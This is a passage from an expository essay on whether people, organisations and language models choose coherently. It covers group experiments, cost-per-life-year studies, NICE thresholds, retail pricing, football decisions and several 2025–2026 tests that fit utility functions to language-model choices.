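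In another game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half of the average. If everyone expects everyone else to reason this through, they will all pick zero. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, according to Conversable Economist's *are groups more rational than individuals* (2012), but the lowest number doesn't always win. If the average is 30, 15 beats 0. Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The decision maker matters*, found that groups learned faster than individuals but weren't smarter as such. Decision Science News' *Why do people choose to work alone or on teams?* describes another experiment, in which teams won more often than individuals. However, participants chose whether to join a team, so the two sets of people may have differed from the start.

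Groups can lose by pursuing their own interests too well. In the trust game, one player sends some of her money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to send back. If the first player has $10 and sends all of it, the two have $30 to share. If she sends $4, they have only $18 between them. Findings vary on how groups play this game. Conversable Economist reports that groups send and return less than individuals do. Charness and Sutter's *Suggested further reading*, a list of studies accompanying their review, includes one in which groups sent about as much as individuals but returned less, and another in which they sent less but returned only slightly less.

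The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Blinder and Morgan, in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, ran one experiment on a statistical problem and another in which people set monetary policy for a simulated economy. Groups made better decisions than individuals on average and were no slower. But *Effort and Performance* cites studies in which mutual funds run by teams did no better than funds run by one manager, and sometimes worse. It also cites evidence that some groups outperform even their most capable member.

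### Organisations as rivals

A machine that competes with a firm faces the firm's procedures as well as its employees. Even when a firm's choices fit a utility function, its procedures help determine which one. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) models a firm in which two managers judge projects. A positive number in the table means a manager or the firm would probably approve a project with that result. The last column gives the value of a bet with an even chance of winning or losing 10.

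| | Loss of 10 | Gain of 10 | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | −5 | 15 | 5 |
| Second manager | −35 | 25 | −5 |
| Firm, if both must approve | −40 | 15 | −12.5 |
| Firm, if either can approve | −5 | 40 | 17.5 |

Neither manager seeks or avoids risk for its own sake, but the firm avoids risk if both must approve a project and seeks risk if either can approve it alone. Someone who tested the two managers separately would also need to know the approval rule to predict whether the firm would take the bet. Changing that rule could reverse the firm's attitude to risk, even if the managers and what they want stayed the same.

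## Field evidence from public agencies and firms

Agencies and firms record what they spend and earn, so researchers can search those records for losses that a more coherent organisation would have avoided. Suppose a hospital spends $5 million for every life it saves in its transplant programme, but turns down the chance to save lives in its emergency department for $1 million each. Moving $5 million from transplants to emergencies would lose one life and save five, so the hospital would save four more lives for the same money.

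### The hospital argument

Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with Robert, an administrator from an experiment published in 2000. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and recruiting doctors. Most participants were angry with him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and some alternatives, such as a dialysis machine that would save three lives for $100,000 and hygiene training for nurses that would save a hundred lives for $10,000. Robert cares only about saving lives, but he can't spend the same money on both the boy and other people.

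If Robert saves as many lives as his budget allows, we can describe him as having a single price for a life. At a price of $500,000, for example, he takes every option that saves a life for less and rejects every option that costs more. If no single price fits his choices, he is funding one option while rejecting another that costs less per life, and he could save more people by moving money from the first to the second.

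The argument is about the next dollar each programme gets, not its average cost. Let Lᵢ(xᵢ) be the number of lives that programme i saves with a budget of xᵢ, and Lᵢ′(xᵢ) the number of extra lives per extra dollar. If each programme saves fewer extra lives as its budget grows, then under the best division of the money

L₁′(x₁) = L₂′(x₂) = L₃′(x₃) = …

for all the programmes he funds. The price of a life is one divided by this number. A vaccination campaign that has saved a thousand people for $1,000 each may already have reached everyone who is easy to find, and may need $2 million to save the next person. Its low average cost would then be no reason to expand it.

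Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, any price in that range fits his choices equally well. He may find pricing a life repugnant and keep rearranging the budget until he can't see how to save anyone else.

The argument assumes everyone agrees on one goal. If Robert thinks saving one ten-year-old is as good as saving five seventy-year-olds, he might spend $100,000 to save two children instead of eight pensioners. He would save six fewer lives but do more good by his own weights. Yudkowsky points out that Robert would still have to use the same weights throughout the budget. Otherwise he could rearrange his spending to save more children without losing any pensioners, or more pensioners without losing any children.

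It also assumes that Robert can fund programmes in small pieces. A programme that would save 100,000 people for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but he can't afford it. If he has $4 million left at the end of the year, he may have to spend it on saving eight people, even though another programme would save fifteen for $5 million.

Finally, Robert has to control all of the money and know what each programme would achieve. If he wrongly believes that hygiene training does nothing, he will let people die even if his preferences are perfectly coherent.

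### What Americans paid for a year of life

In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected estimates of what 587 interventions in the United States cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life |
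|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 | $42,000 |

This spread alone doesn't show that anyone wasted money, because a country could fund all the cheap interventions and none of the expensive ones. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tengs and John Graham therefore looked at how widely Americans used each intervention. They had national figures for 185 interventions, and experts estimated what share of the people who could benefit from each one received it.

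Tengs summarised the results in a 1997 report for a think tank, the National Center for Policy Analysis. The 185 interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. If the country had spent the same sum on the most cost-effective ones, it would have saved 1,230,000 years. That would have meant funding every intervention that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved, and none that cost more. Tengs estimated that the existing spending pattern lost about 60,000 lives a year, and found no relationship between an intervention's cost-effectiveness and how widely people used it.

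Controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Testing black newborns for sickle cell disease and treating those who had it cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of black newborns did not get the test. Moving $45,000 from emission controls to newborn testing and treatment would have lost about three days of life and saved 192 years.

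Tengs also calculated what the country would achieve under different rules with the $210 million a year it was spending on ten interventions.

| How to spend the $210 million | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| As the country did at the time | 7,645 |
| Start with the programmes that save the most years | 8,357 |
| Start with the cheapest programmes | 8,367 |
| Start with the programmes that affect the most people | 8,999 |
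| Start with the lowest cost per year of life | 9,325 |

Each of the four rules ranks the programmes completely and transitively, so an official who followed any of them would be consistent. All four did better than the existing pattern on these ten programmes, but only the last is designed to save as many years of life as possible for the money. An official who funded the cheapest programmes first, for example, would soon pay $22,112 a year to ban asbestos in automatic transmissions, which saves about three hours of life.

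Unlike Robert, no single official could have taken the phosphorus plants' money and spent it on testing babies, because the study counted private as well as public spending. Congress could have taxed the plants and paid for the tests, but its members disagree about how to weigh workers against newborns, and Arrow's theorem gives no reason to expect their votes to settle on one set of weights. The gap is therefore more evidence of what a group can lose without a common budget than of a flaw in anyone's preferences.

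### Rules that nobody adopted

Graham called the loss of 60,000 lives "statistical murder", and the number became famous in American debates about regulation. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) objected that much of the supposed waste had never happened. Of the 185 interventions, 90 were environmental measures, and the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of those into effect. Nobody had proposed the most expensive item on the longer list of 587, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved.

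If plants weren't paying for a control, no one could move the money to something better. An agency that rejects such a control because it costs too much is doing what Robert would do, so counting its cost as money spent makes a consistent decision look inconsistent.

Others made similar complaints. Puskin (1996), commenting on the list of 587, noted that regulators had sometimes chosen a cheaper option than the one listed or decided not to regulate, and found that errors from a secondary source had greatly inflated some costs of controlling radioactive emissions. The problem predated Tengs's work. The US budget office, OMB, describes an earlier table, based on analyses from the 1970s and 1980s, in which the cost of saving one life ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to billions. In *What should OIRA do?*, his comments to the White House office that reviews regulations, the economist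 Frank Ackerman argues that many of the most expensive rules on such lists were never adopted or proposed.

Tengs told the Senate that the study had assumed only 20 of the 185 interventions were not in use at all. The experts she consulted thought that firms might be using some controls without being legally required to. Heinzerling replied that the study still counted at least 59 environmental measures as partly in use although no agency had ordered them. She found it implausible that firms would voluntarily spend millions of dollars for each life saved.

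Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stood by the conclusion that moving resources could save more lives for the same money. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, accepted that a study may include measures that nobody has adopted, but complained that Tengs and Graham still had not published the level of use they assumed for each measure. Without those figures, readers cannot work out how many of the 60,000 lives depend on money that nobody was spending.

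The objection removes only part of the gap. According to Heinzerling, more than half of the potential to save lives was in medicine and only about 5% in toxin control. The missing sickle cell tests were a real missed opportunity, regardless of what happened at the paper mills. But some of the money for extra medical care would have come from toxin controls, so the total is unreliable.

Some of the spread in costs also comes from disagreement between analysts. The list of 587 includes controls on arsenic from glass plants twice, at $2.3 million per year of life saved by one estimate and $51 million by another. Both figures estimate the same cost, and an agency that adopts the control doesn't know which is right.

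Heinzerling also rejected the way Tengs and Graham measured success. They counted years of life instead of lives and discounted future years by 5% a year. If a measure saves a 35-year-old who lives another 42 years, the last of those years counts as about an eighth of a year. Heinzerling objected that this method lowers the measured benefit of preventing cancer, which mostly affects older people and takes a long time to develop. Tengs and Graham also didn't count the benefits of preventing non-fatal illness or damage to wildlife.

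The hospital argument can't settle these disputes because they are about goals. An agency that counts every life equally, or wants clean rivers as well as longer lives, may coherently choose a budget that looks wasteful to Tengs. But it would still have to weigh rivers against lives in the same way across its programmes.

Placing inconsistent values on life matters less when programmes differ widely in cost. Graham and James Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 earlier analyses of life-saving programmes, 24 of which put a dollar value on a life. Those values ranged from $55,000 to $7 million, yet the choice of value usually made no difference to the policy implications. Almost any value would justify a programme that saves a year of life for $236 and rule out one that spends billions to do the same. If an agency switches between valuing a year of life at $100,000 and at $600,000, its inconsistency loses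 lives only when a programme's cost per year of life falls between those two figures.

### A single price for health

England's health service comes closer to having Robert's single price. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether new treatments are worth what the National Health Service would pay for them. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less than one. For about two decades, its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

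NICE makes some exceptions. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, and it accepts much higher costs for certain very rare diseases. These exceptions mean that the same money buys fewer QALYs in total, but they don't make NICE incoherent, any more than Robert's extra weight for children makes him incoherent.

A price can be consistent but too high. The health service has a limited budget, so when it pays for a new drug it has to do less of something else. In *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015), Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated what the displaced care would have achieved. They compared 152 local health authorities in England to see how spending on different groups of diseases affected deaths, then converted the results into QALYs. Their central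 estimate was that the health service produced one QALY for every £12,936 it spent in 2008.

If NICE approves a drug that costs £30,000 per QALY and the health service spends £10 million a year on it, patients who take the drug gain about 333 QALYs a year. Other patients lose about 773, by Claxton's estimate. The loss occurs because the service pays more for a QALY from the new drug than for one from the care it already provides. It would occur even if NICE applied its limit with perfect consistency to every new drug.

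The estimate is uncertain because Claxton and colleagues could measure the effect of spending on deaths only for some groups of diseases, and they needed further assumptions to estimate the effect on quality of life. They calculated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000, but that probability depends on the same assumptions. Prices have also risen since 2008, so the estimate is not directly comparable with a limit set today.

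*Is an Ounce of Prevention Worth a Pound of Cure?* (Stephen Martin, James Lomas and Claxton, 2020) found a similar gap elsewhere in the budget. It estimated that local public health programmes in England produced a QALY for about £3,800, compared with about £13,500 for health care. If both figures are right for marginal as well as average spending, moving £1 million from health care to public health would lose about 74 QALYs and gain about 263.

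In December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's limit would rise to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY as part of a medicines agreement with the United States. If Claxton's estimate is roughly right, this moves the limit further from the one that would produce the most health. But the government had other goals, including investment by drug companies and tariff-free exports of medicines to the United States. A health economist may think these goals are not worth the lost QALYs, but that is a disagreement about what the government should want and doesn't show that its preferences are incoherent.

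### Clear goals and performance

Most agencies have nothing like NICE's limit. Their laws tell them to do several things and rarely say how much of one is worth giving up for another. Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey (2005), in *Goal Ambiguity and Organizational Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies*, tested whether agencies with vaguer goals perform worse. They measured vagueness in three ways:

- how much room an agency has to interpret the laws it carries out;
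- how many of its performance measures rely on subjective judgement or count work done instead of results;
- how many goals and targets it has, which makes it harder to tell which matter most.

Chun and Rainey measured performance with a survey from 2000 in which federal employees rated things such as their agency's management, its service to the public, and the quality and quantity of its work. Agencies with vaguer goals generally got lower ratings, even after Chun and Rainey controlled for other agency characteristics.

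This fits the idea that clear priorities help, but the evidence has a few weaknesses. Employees who know their agency's goals may rate it higher because they feel better about working there. Some work is also harder both to define and to do well. A pension office can count the cheques it sends on time, while diplomats may never know whether they prevented a war. If Congress gave diplomats an easily counted target, such as the number of meetings held, their goals would be clearer but their work might get worse.

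Vagueness is also only loosely related to incoherence. An agency that can't say whether it would rather inspect more factories or answer more complaints has a preferential gap like the would-be lawyer's. It will waste money only if it handles its choices badly, for example by closing an inspection office one year and paying more to reopen it the next.

In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal (2009) simulated organisations that improve by trying small changes and keeping those that help. When the organisations pursued many weakly related goals at once, they stopped improving because they could hardly ever find a change that helped with all of them.

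An organisation that requires every change to help with all its goals has fewer acceptable changes as it adds goals, just as John and David have fewer pizzas to choose from when each can veto any pizza. Suppose a random change is as likely to help as to harm each goal, independently of the others. Then half of all changes are acceptable with one goal, one in 32 with five, and about one in a thousand with ten.

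Ethiraj and Levinthal found that the organisations did better when they pursued only some of their goals, gave different goals to different units, or pursued different goals at different times. These arrangements resemble the company with three chief executives that Grace uses as an example of waste. A school that spends one year on reading and the next on mathematics looks inconsistent, but its pupils may end up better at both than if it had made only changes that helped with both at once.

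An organisation with a fixed exchange rate between its goals wouldn't get stuck in this way either, since it could accept a small loss on one goal for a larger gain on another. The simulations therefore support two opposite remedies: making the organisation's preferences complete, or letting its attention move from goal to goal. Moving attention has the practical advantage that nobody needs to agree on how many points in reading are worth one in mathematics.

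### Uniform rules in firms

Firms are easier to judge because their owners mostly agree on one goal, profit, which an accountant can measure. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow (2019), in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same price for a product in all their shops, even though customers are much more sensitive to price in some places than in others. They estimated that this costs the median chain about $16 million in profit a year.

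For example, suppose a chain pays $2 for a jar of coffee and sells it in two shops, one in a rich district and one in a poor district. Shoppers in the rich district would buy no jars at $10, and ten more a day for each dollar below that. Shoppers in the poor district would buy none at $6, and twenty more a day for each dollar below that.

| | Rich district | Poor district | Total profit per day |
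|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate prices | $6.00, 40 jars | $4.00, 40 jars | $240 |
| Best single price | $4.67, 53 jars | $4.67, 27 jars | $213 |

The single price costs the chain 11% of its profit on coffee. It also makes coffee more expensive for poor customers and cheaper for rich ones. DellaVigna and Gentzkow expect uniform pricing to have this effect in reality.

A chain that cares only about profit has no reason to treat a jar in a rich district and a jar in a poor one as the same thing, even though charging one price everywhere looks more consistent than charging $6 in one place and $4 in another. It should care about how much profit the next change in price would bring, just as Robert should care about how many lives the next dollar would save. The chain would make more profit by raising the price from $4.67 in the rich district and lowering it in the poor one.

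The chains may have good reasons for the rule. People in the industry told DellaVigna and Gentzkow that customers might resent paying different prices, which could harm the brand, but they also mentioned managers' reluctance to change. If working out and defending separate prices cost more than $16 million a year, the chains would do better to keep the uniform rule than to move closer to the ideal.

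Philipp Krüger, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar (2015) studied another uniform rule in *The WACC Fallacy*. When considering investments, many firms with several divisions discount future income at the same annual rate in every division. The rate should be higher for riskier investments because investors demand a higher return for bearing the risk.

Suppose a firm owns a water utility, for which the right discount rate is 7%, and a mining business, for which it is 13%, but uses 10% for both. The utility could spend $100 million on pipes that would bring in $8.5 million a year forever. At 7%, that income is worth 8.5/0.07 = $121 million, so the pipes would be a good investment. At 10%, it seems to be worth only $85 million, so the firm turns the pipes down. The firm does open a $100 million mine that brings in $11.5 million a year forever, because that income seems to be worth $115 million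 at 10%, but at 13% it is really worth about $88 million.

Krüger, Landier and Thesmar predicted that firms using one discount rate for all their divisions would invest too much in the riskier ones and too little in the safer ones. They found that divisions did invest more when they were riskier than the firm as a whole. In takeovers, a firm that applies its own low rate to a riskier target will tend to pay too much, and they found that the buyer's shareholders did worse on the announcement when the target was riskier than the buyer. The difference was 0.8% of the value of the buyer's shares.

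The firm in the example uses the same 10% rate for every project. A rival that guessed a new rate for each project, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, would be less consistent but might lose less, depending on how far off its guesses were.

### Football teams that kick too often

*Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2006) tests decisions in American football, where the goal is unusually clear. Teams want to win, and those that win more also tend to earn more. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth down, it usually kicks the ball, either to score three points or to push the opponents back. It can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponents get the ball at that spot.

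One of Romer's examples is a team on its fourth attempt, two yards from the opponents' goal line, early in a game. A kick is almost certain to score three points. Trying for a touchdown has about a three in seven chance of scoring seven, which also averages three points. But if the attempt fails, the opponents start two yards from their own goal line, a much worse position than they usually get after a successful kick. Trying for a touchdown is therefore better on average, though most coaches would kick.

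Romer applied this reasoning to the whole field by using games from three seasons to estimate the value of having the ball at each position. He used first-quarter plays, because scoring more points on average is close to the best way to win at that stage. By his estimates, teams should have gone for it on 1,068 of the fourth downs he studied, but they kicked on 959 of them. When kicking was better, they almost always kicked. Choosing correctly would have raised a typical team's chance of winning a game by about two percentage points, or roughly one extra win every three seasons.

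The coaches made the same kind of mistake again and again, so they would score well on the statistical measure of coherence. Their choices may even have been coherent with another goal, keeping their jobs. If fans and owners blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a cautious defeat, he has a reason to kick. In that case the team loses games because its coach has a slightly different goal. If the coaches instead misjudged the odds, their mistake was like Bob's in the betting market, and making their preferences more coherent wouldn't have corrected it.

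### How firms survive their mistakes

Competition did not quickly remove any of these losses. A $16 million loss matters to a large chain's shareholders but doesn't threaten the chain's survival, particularly if its rivals price the same way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found that differences in average prices between chains were roughly what a profit-maximising chain would choose, so the chains get the most important decision about right and lose money on the finer ones.

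Football teams are even better protected from market selection, because the league limits the number of teams. If every team kicks too often, half of them still win each week. Among firms, market selection drives out those that do worse than their rivals, so a mistake that every firm makes doesn't drive any of them out. A firm with a strong brand or a good location can also survive mistakes that a weaker rival could not.

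A team or firm can gain an advantage by correcting a mistake its rivals still make, as long as it knows what the mistake is. Football coaches now go for it on fourth down much more often than they did in Romer's data. The change came after analysts spent years publishing calculations like his and teams hired some of those analysts. The coaches didn't need a new goal or more coherent preferences to make this change, only better estimates of which choices help win games.

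## Tests of preference coherence in language models

Researchers can search systematically for contradictory choices much more easily in a language model, which is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, than in a public agency or a football team. They can ask the model as many questions as they want, whereas an agency or team makes only the choices that its work brings up.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

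In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, receiving $5,000, or AI systems gaining the right to own property. These form almost 125,000 pairs, so they used a sample of about 9,000. For each pair in the sample, they asked a model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

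They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies somewhat from one answer to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a coffee mug, a parrot and $5,000 have average utilities of −1, 0 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the parrot over the mug 84% of the time, the $5,000 over the parrot 84% of the time, and the $5,000 over the mug 98% of the time. If it often picks the mug over the $5,000 instead, these utilities don't describe it.

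To test the fit, Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utilities from some of the pairs and used them to predict which outcome the model would favour in the rest. They report a held-out accuracy (the share of these predictions that were correct) of 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50.3% for a program that answers at random.

Across 23 models, held-out accuracy rose with the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correlation of 0.76. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided every comparison. More capable models also gave lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, utilities closer to the average utility of the prizes, so the evidence covers expected utility as well as transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models form value systems that become more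 coherent with scale.

Completeness is harder to test this way, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't leave two outcomes unranked. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but the would-be lawyer could also name a career if forced to. Thornley's test for a gap is to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

### Improving an outcome step by step

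In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) apply a similar test to language models. They argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. The held-out check addresses part of this objection, since random answers fail it. But it doesn't show whether a model's choices change sensibly when one of the options gets better.

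Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from the earlier study and made a seven-step ladder from each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. For example, a ladder might run from a very poor generator to an excellent one. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, and people reviewed them. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of the steps was clear, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

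The test compared each of the seven versions on a ladder with the same 30 statements, 20 times per statement. For each ladder and statement, this gives a series of seven win rates, which passes if no version wins less often than a worse one. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, from worst version to best, pass. If the fifth were 48%, the series would fail because the fourth is 50%. A model's score is the share of its 3,000 series that pass.

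The table gives scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest. With reasoning on, the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The last column shows how often the model picked the better of two versions from the same ladder when it compared them directly.

| | Score, reasoning off | Score, reasoning on | Direct comparisons correct, off and on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8%, 98.5% |
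| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4%, 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0%, 99.4% |

The models could nearly always tell which version was better, but their choices between each version and other statements often didn't reflect this. Reasoning mattered more than size, since the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than either larger model without it. Mini also scored higher than Standard with and without reasoning.

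A likely explanation is that a model without reasoning has to answer immediately, so the wording of each comparison can trigger a different response. If it first writes out what is at stake, it has a better chance of weighing the same things each time. Making the model larger doesn't give it this chance. Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out an ordering the model already has rather than creating one. They point out that reasoning raised GPT-5.4 Standard's score from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. This evidence is weak because only one ladder covered religion, compared with four for life and species.

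The benefit of reasoning was also much smaller outside the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning raised the score of Opus 4.6 from 76.0% to 80.1% and that of Nemotron-3-Super from 71.9% to 74.0%, but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. Before it was trained as an assistant, GLM-4.5 scored only 10.1%, although the researchers had to read its answers differently. If the comparison is fair, that training raised coherence far more than reasoning did in any model. This would fit Grace's suggestion that the process that produces an agent can make it more coherent.

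### What the ladder score means

The test is strict because a series fails if the win rate falls at any of its six steps, and a single different answer out of 20 can be enough to cause a fall. A model that avoided a fall at 92% of steps, with each step independent of the others, would pass only 61% of the time. The average pass rate across all 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The models did much better by a looser measure. On average, a trend that moves in only one direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in their win rates.

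A fall in the win rate from 90% to 80% counts as a failure, even though the model still usually prefers the ladder's outcome to the other statement. A trader could money-pump the model only if it preferred the worse version of the outcome to the statement and the statement to the better version, so the win rate would have to fall from above 50% to below 50%. The share of failures therefore overstates how easy the model is to exploit.

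In another respect, the test is lenient, because a model passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Rejecting them all may be sensible, since even the best generator would not make up for a war. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average win rates hardly rose from the worst version to the best. A statistical test found a clear trend in 58% of its series, the lowest share of any model. It had also drafted the ladders, which may have raised its score.

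Ajayi and colleagues say their results don't support the claim that coherence rises with scale. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who included some very weak models. Those models' answers were often close to random, which left more room for improvement with scale. Developers also often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge, so some of a small model's coherence may come from a larger one.

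### Averages that hide contradictions

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity in moral judgements. Models read short descriptions of two wrongs and had to say which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, which required turning reasoning off.

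In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the model's answers fitted a single ranking, meaning that it picked the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 50% in every pair. Random answers would fit some ranking in only about one set in 400. When the threshold was raised to 90%, only eight sets (13%) fitted. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the answers fitted a model that has several rankings and draws one of them each time it answers, and 13 sets (22%) did. GPT-5.2 did best, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking at the 50% threshold and six at the 90% threshold.

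Reversing the order of the two wrongs gave a different ranking or a different violation of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, xAI's model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it sixth when the order within each pair was reversed.

Researchers often deal with this by averaging over both orders, but averaging can create a ranking that the model never had. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for three wrongs:

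| | Cruelty is worse than cheating | Cheating is worse than disloyalty | Cruelty is worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reverse order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first order the model's judgements form a cycle, and in the reverse order they form the opposite cycle. Averaged over the two orders, the judgements rank cruelty as worst, then cheating, then disloyalty. The opposite happened with the three councillors, whose coherent rankings combined into a cycle.

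When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of these four models, the average ranking matched none of the sets that produced it. Wasson and colleagues warn that any study that averages over orders before testing for structure can have this problem, a warning that would apply to the fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to find out what a model tends to favour, since a habit of picking the first option is arguably not a preference. But a model that makes purchases for someone will see the options in one particular order, and a seller who can choose the order may be able to exploit that habit.

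Models are more consistent when the choice is simpler. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so, even though they again had to answer immediately. But moving an investment within the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured it. Isolated ants made a similar mistake when offered a decoy nest. These effects changed the models' choices only when two investments were almost equally attractive.

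Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to follow a utility function with a level of risk aversion they chose in advance, and its choices closely matched the target. So a developer can give a model a particular coherent preference, at least over two numbers.

### Whether preferred rewards improve the work

A model could have perfectly coherent preferences and still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering models rewards for good work. They first fitted utilities for seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues did, using outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people from a particular country, or adopting a particular policy. The fits were good, with a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944.

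The researchers then gave each model four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They described each task as a competition and told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. The model did each task once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each was written for.

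| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred reward against less preferred reward | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause funded against no cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The preferred reward made no reliable difference to the models' work (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and it had no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Simply stressing the importance of the competition clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

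Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger difference in utility between the two rewards didn't increase the effect. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated reward.

These results are good evidence that a utility function can fit a model's answers well without describing anything that motivates the model. High held-out accuracy means we can predict whether the model will answer "A" or "B", but not that it will work harder for the outcomes it picks. The argument that coherent machines will outperform people depends on the machines having preferences about outcomes in the world, and consistent answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of such preferences.

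But the models may have treated the sponsor as fiction. A model can follow an exhortation as an instruction even if the competition isn't real, but a reward gives it a reason to try harder only if the reward might be paid. The drop in quality for harmful causes shows that a stated consequence can affect the work. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid those causes, so the drop may reflect that training.

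Preferences might also affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. A translator who would rather save pandas than rats may translate equally well for a panda charity and a rat charity. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. They didn't test the most advanced models, and a short writing task may be a poor guide to how a model works towards a goal for days.

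### Models and people on the same tasks

The earliest of these tests allows the closest comparison with people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, a budget test like the one in the Dutch study, with 100 points to divide in each of 25 rounds. The test had four versions with different pairs of goods, and the model took each version 100 times. The researchers gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative American sample, with instructions as similar as possible. The table shows average consistency scores, where 1 means no contradictions.

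| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for someone else | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

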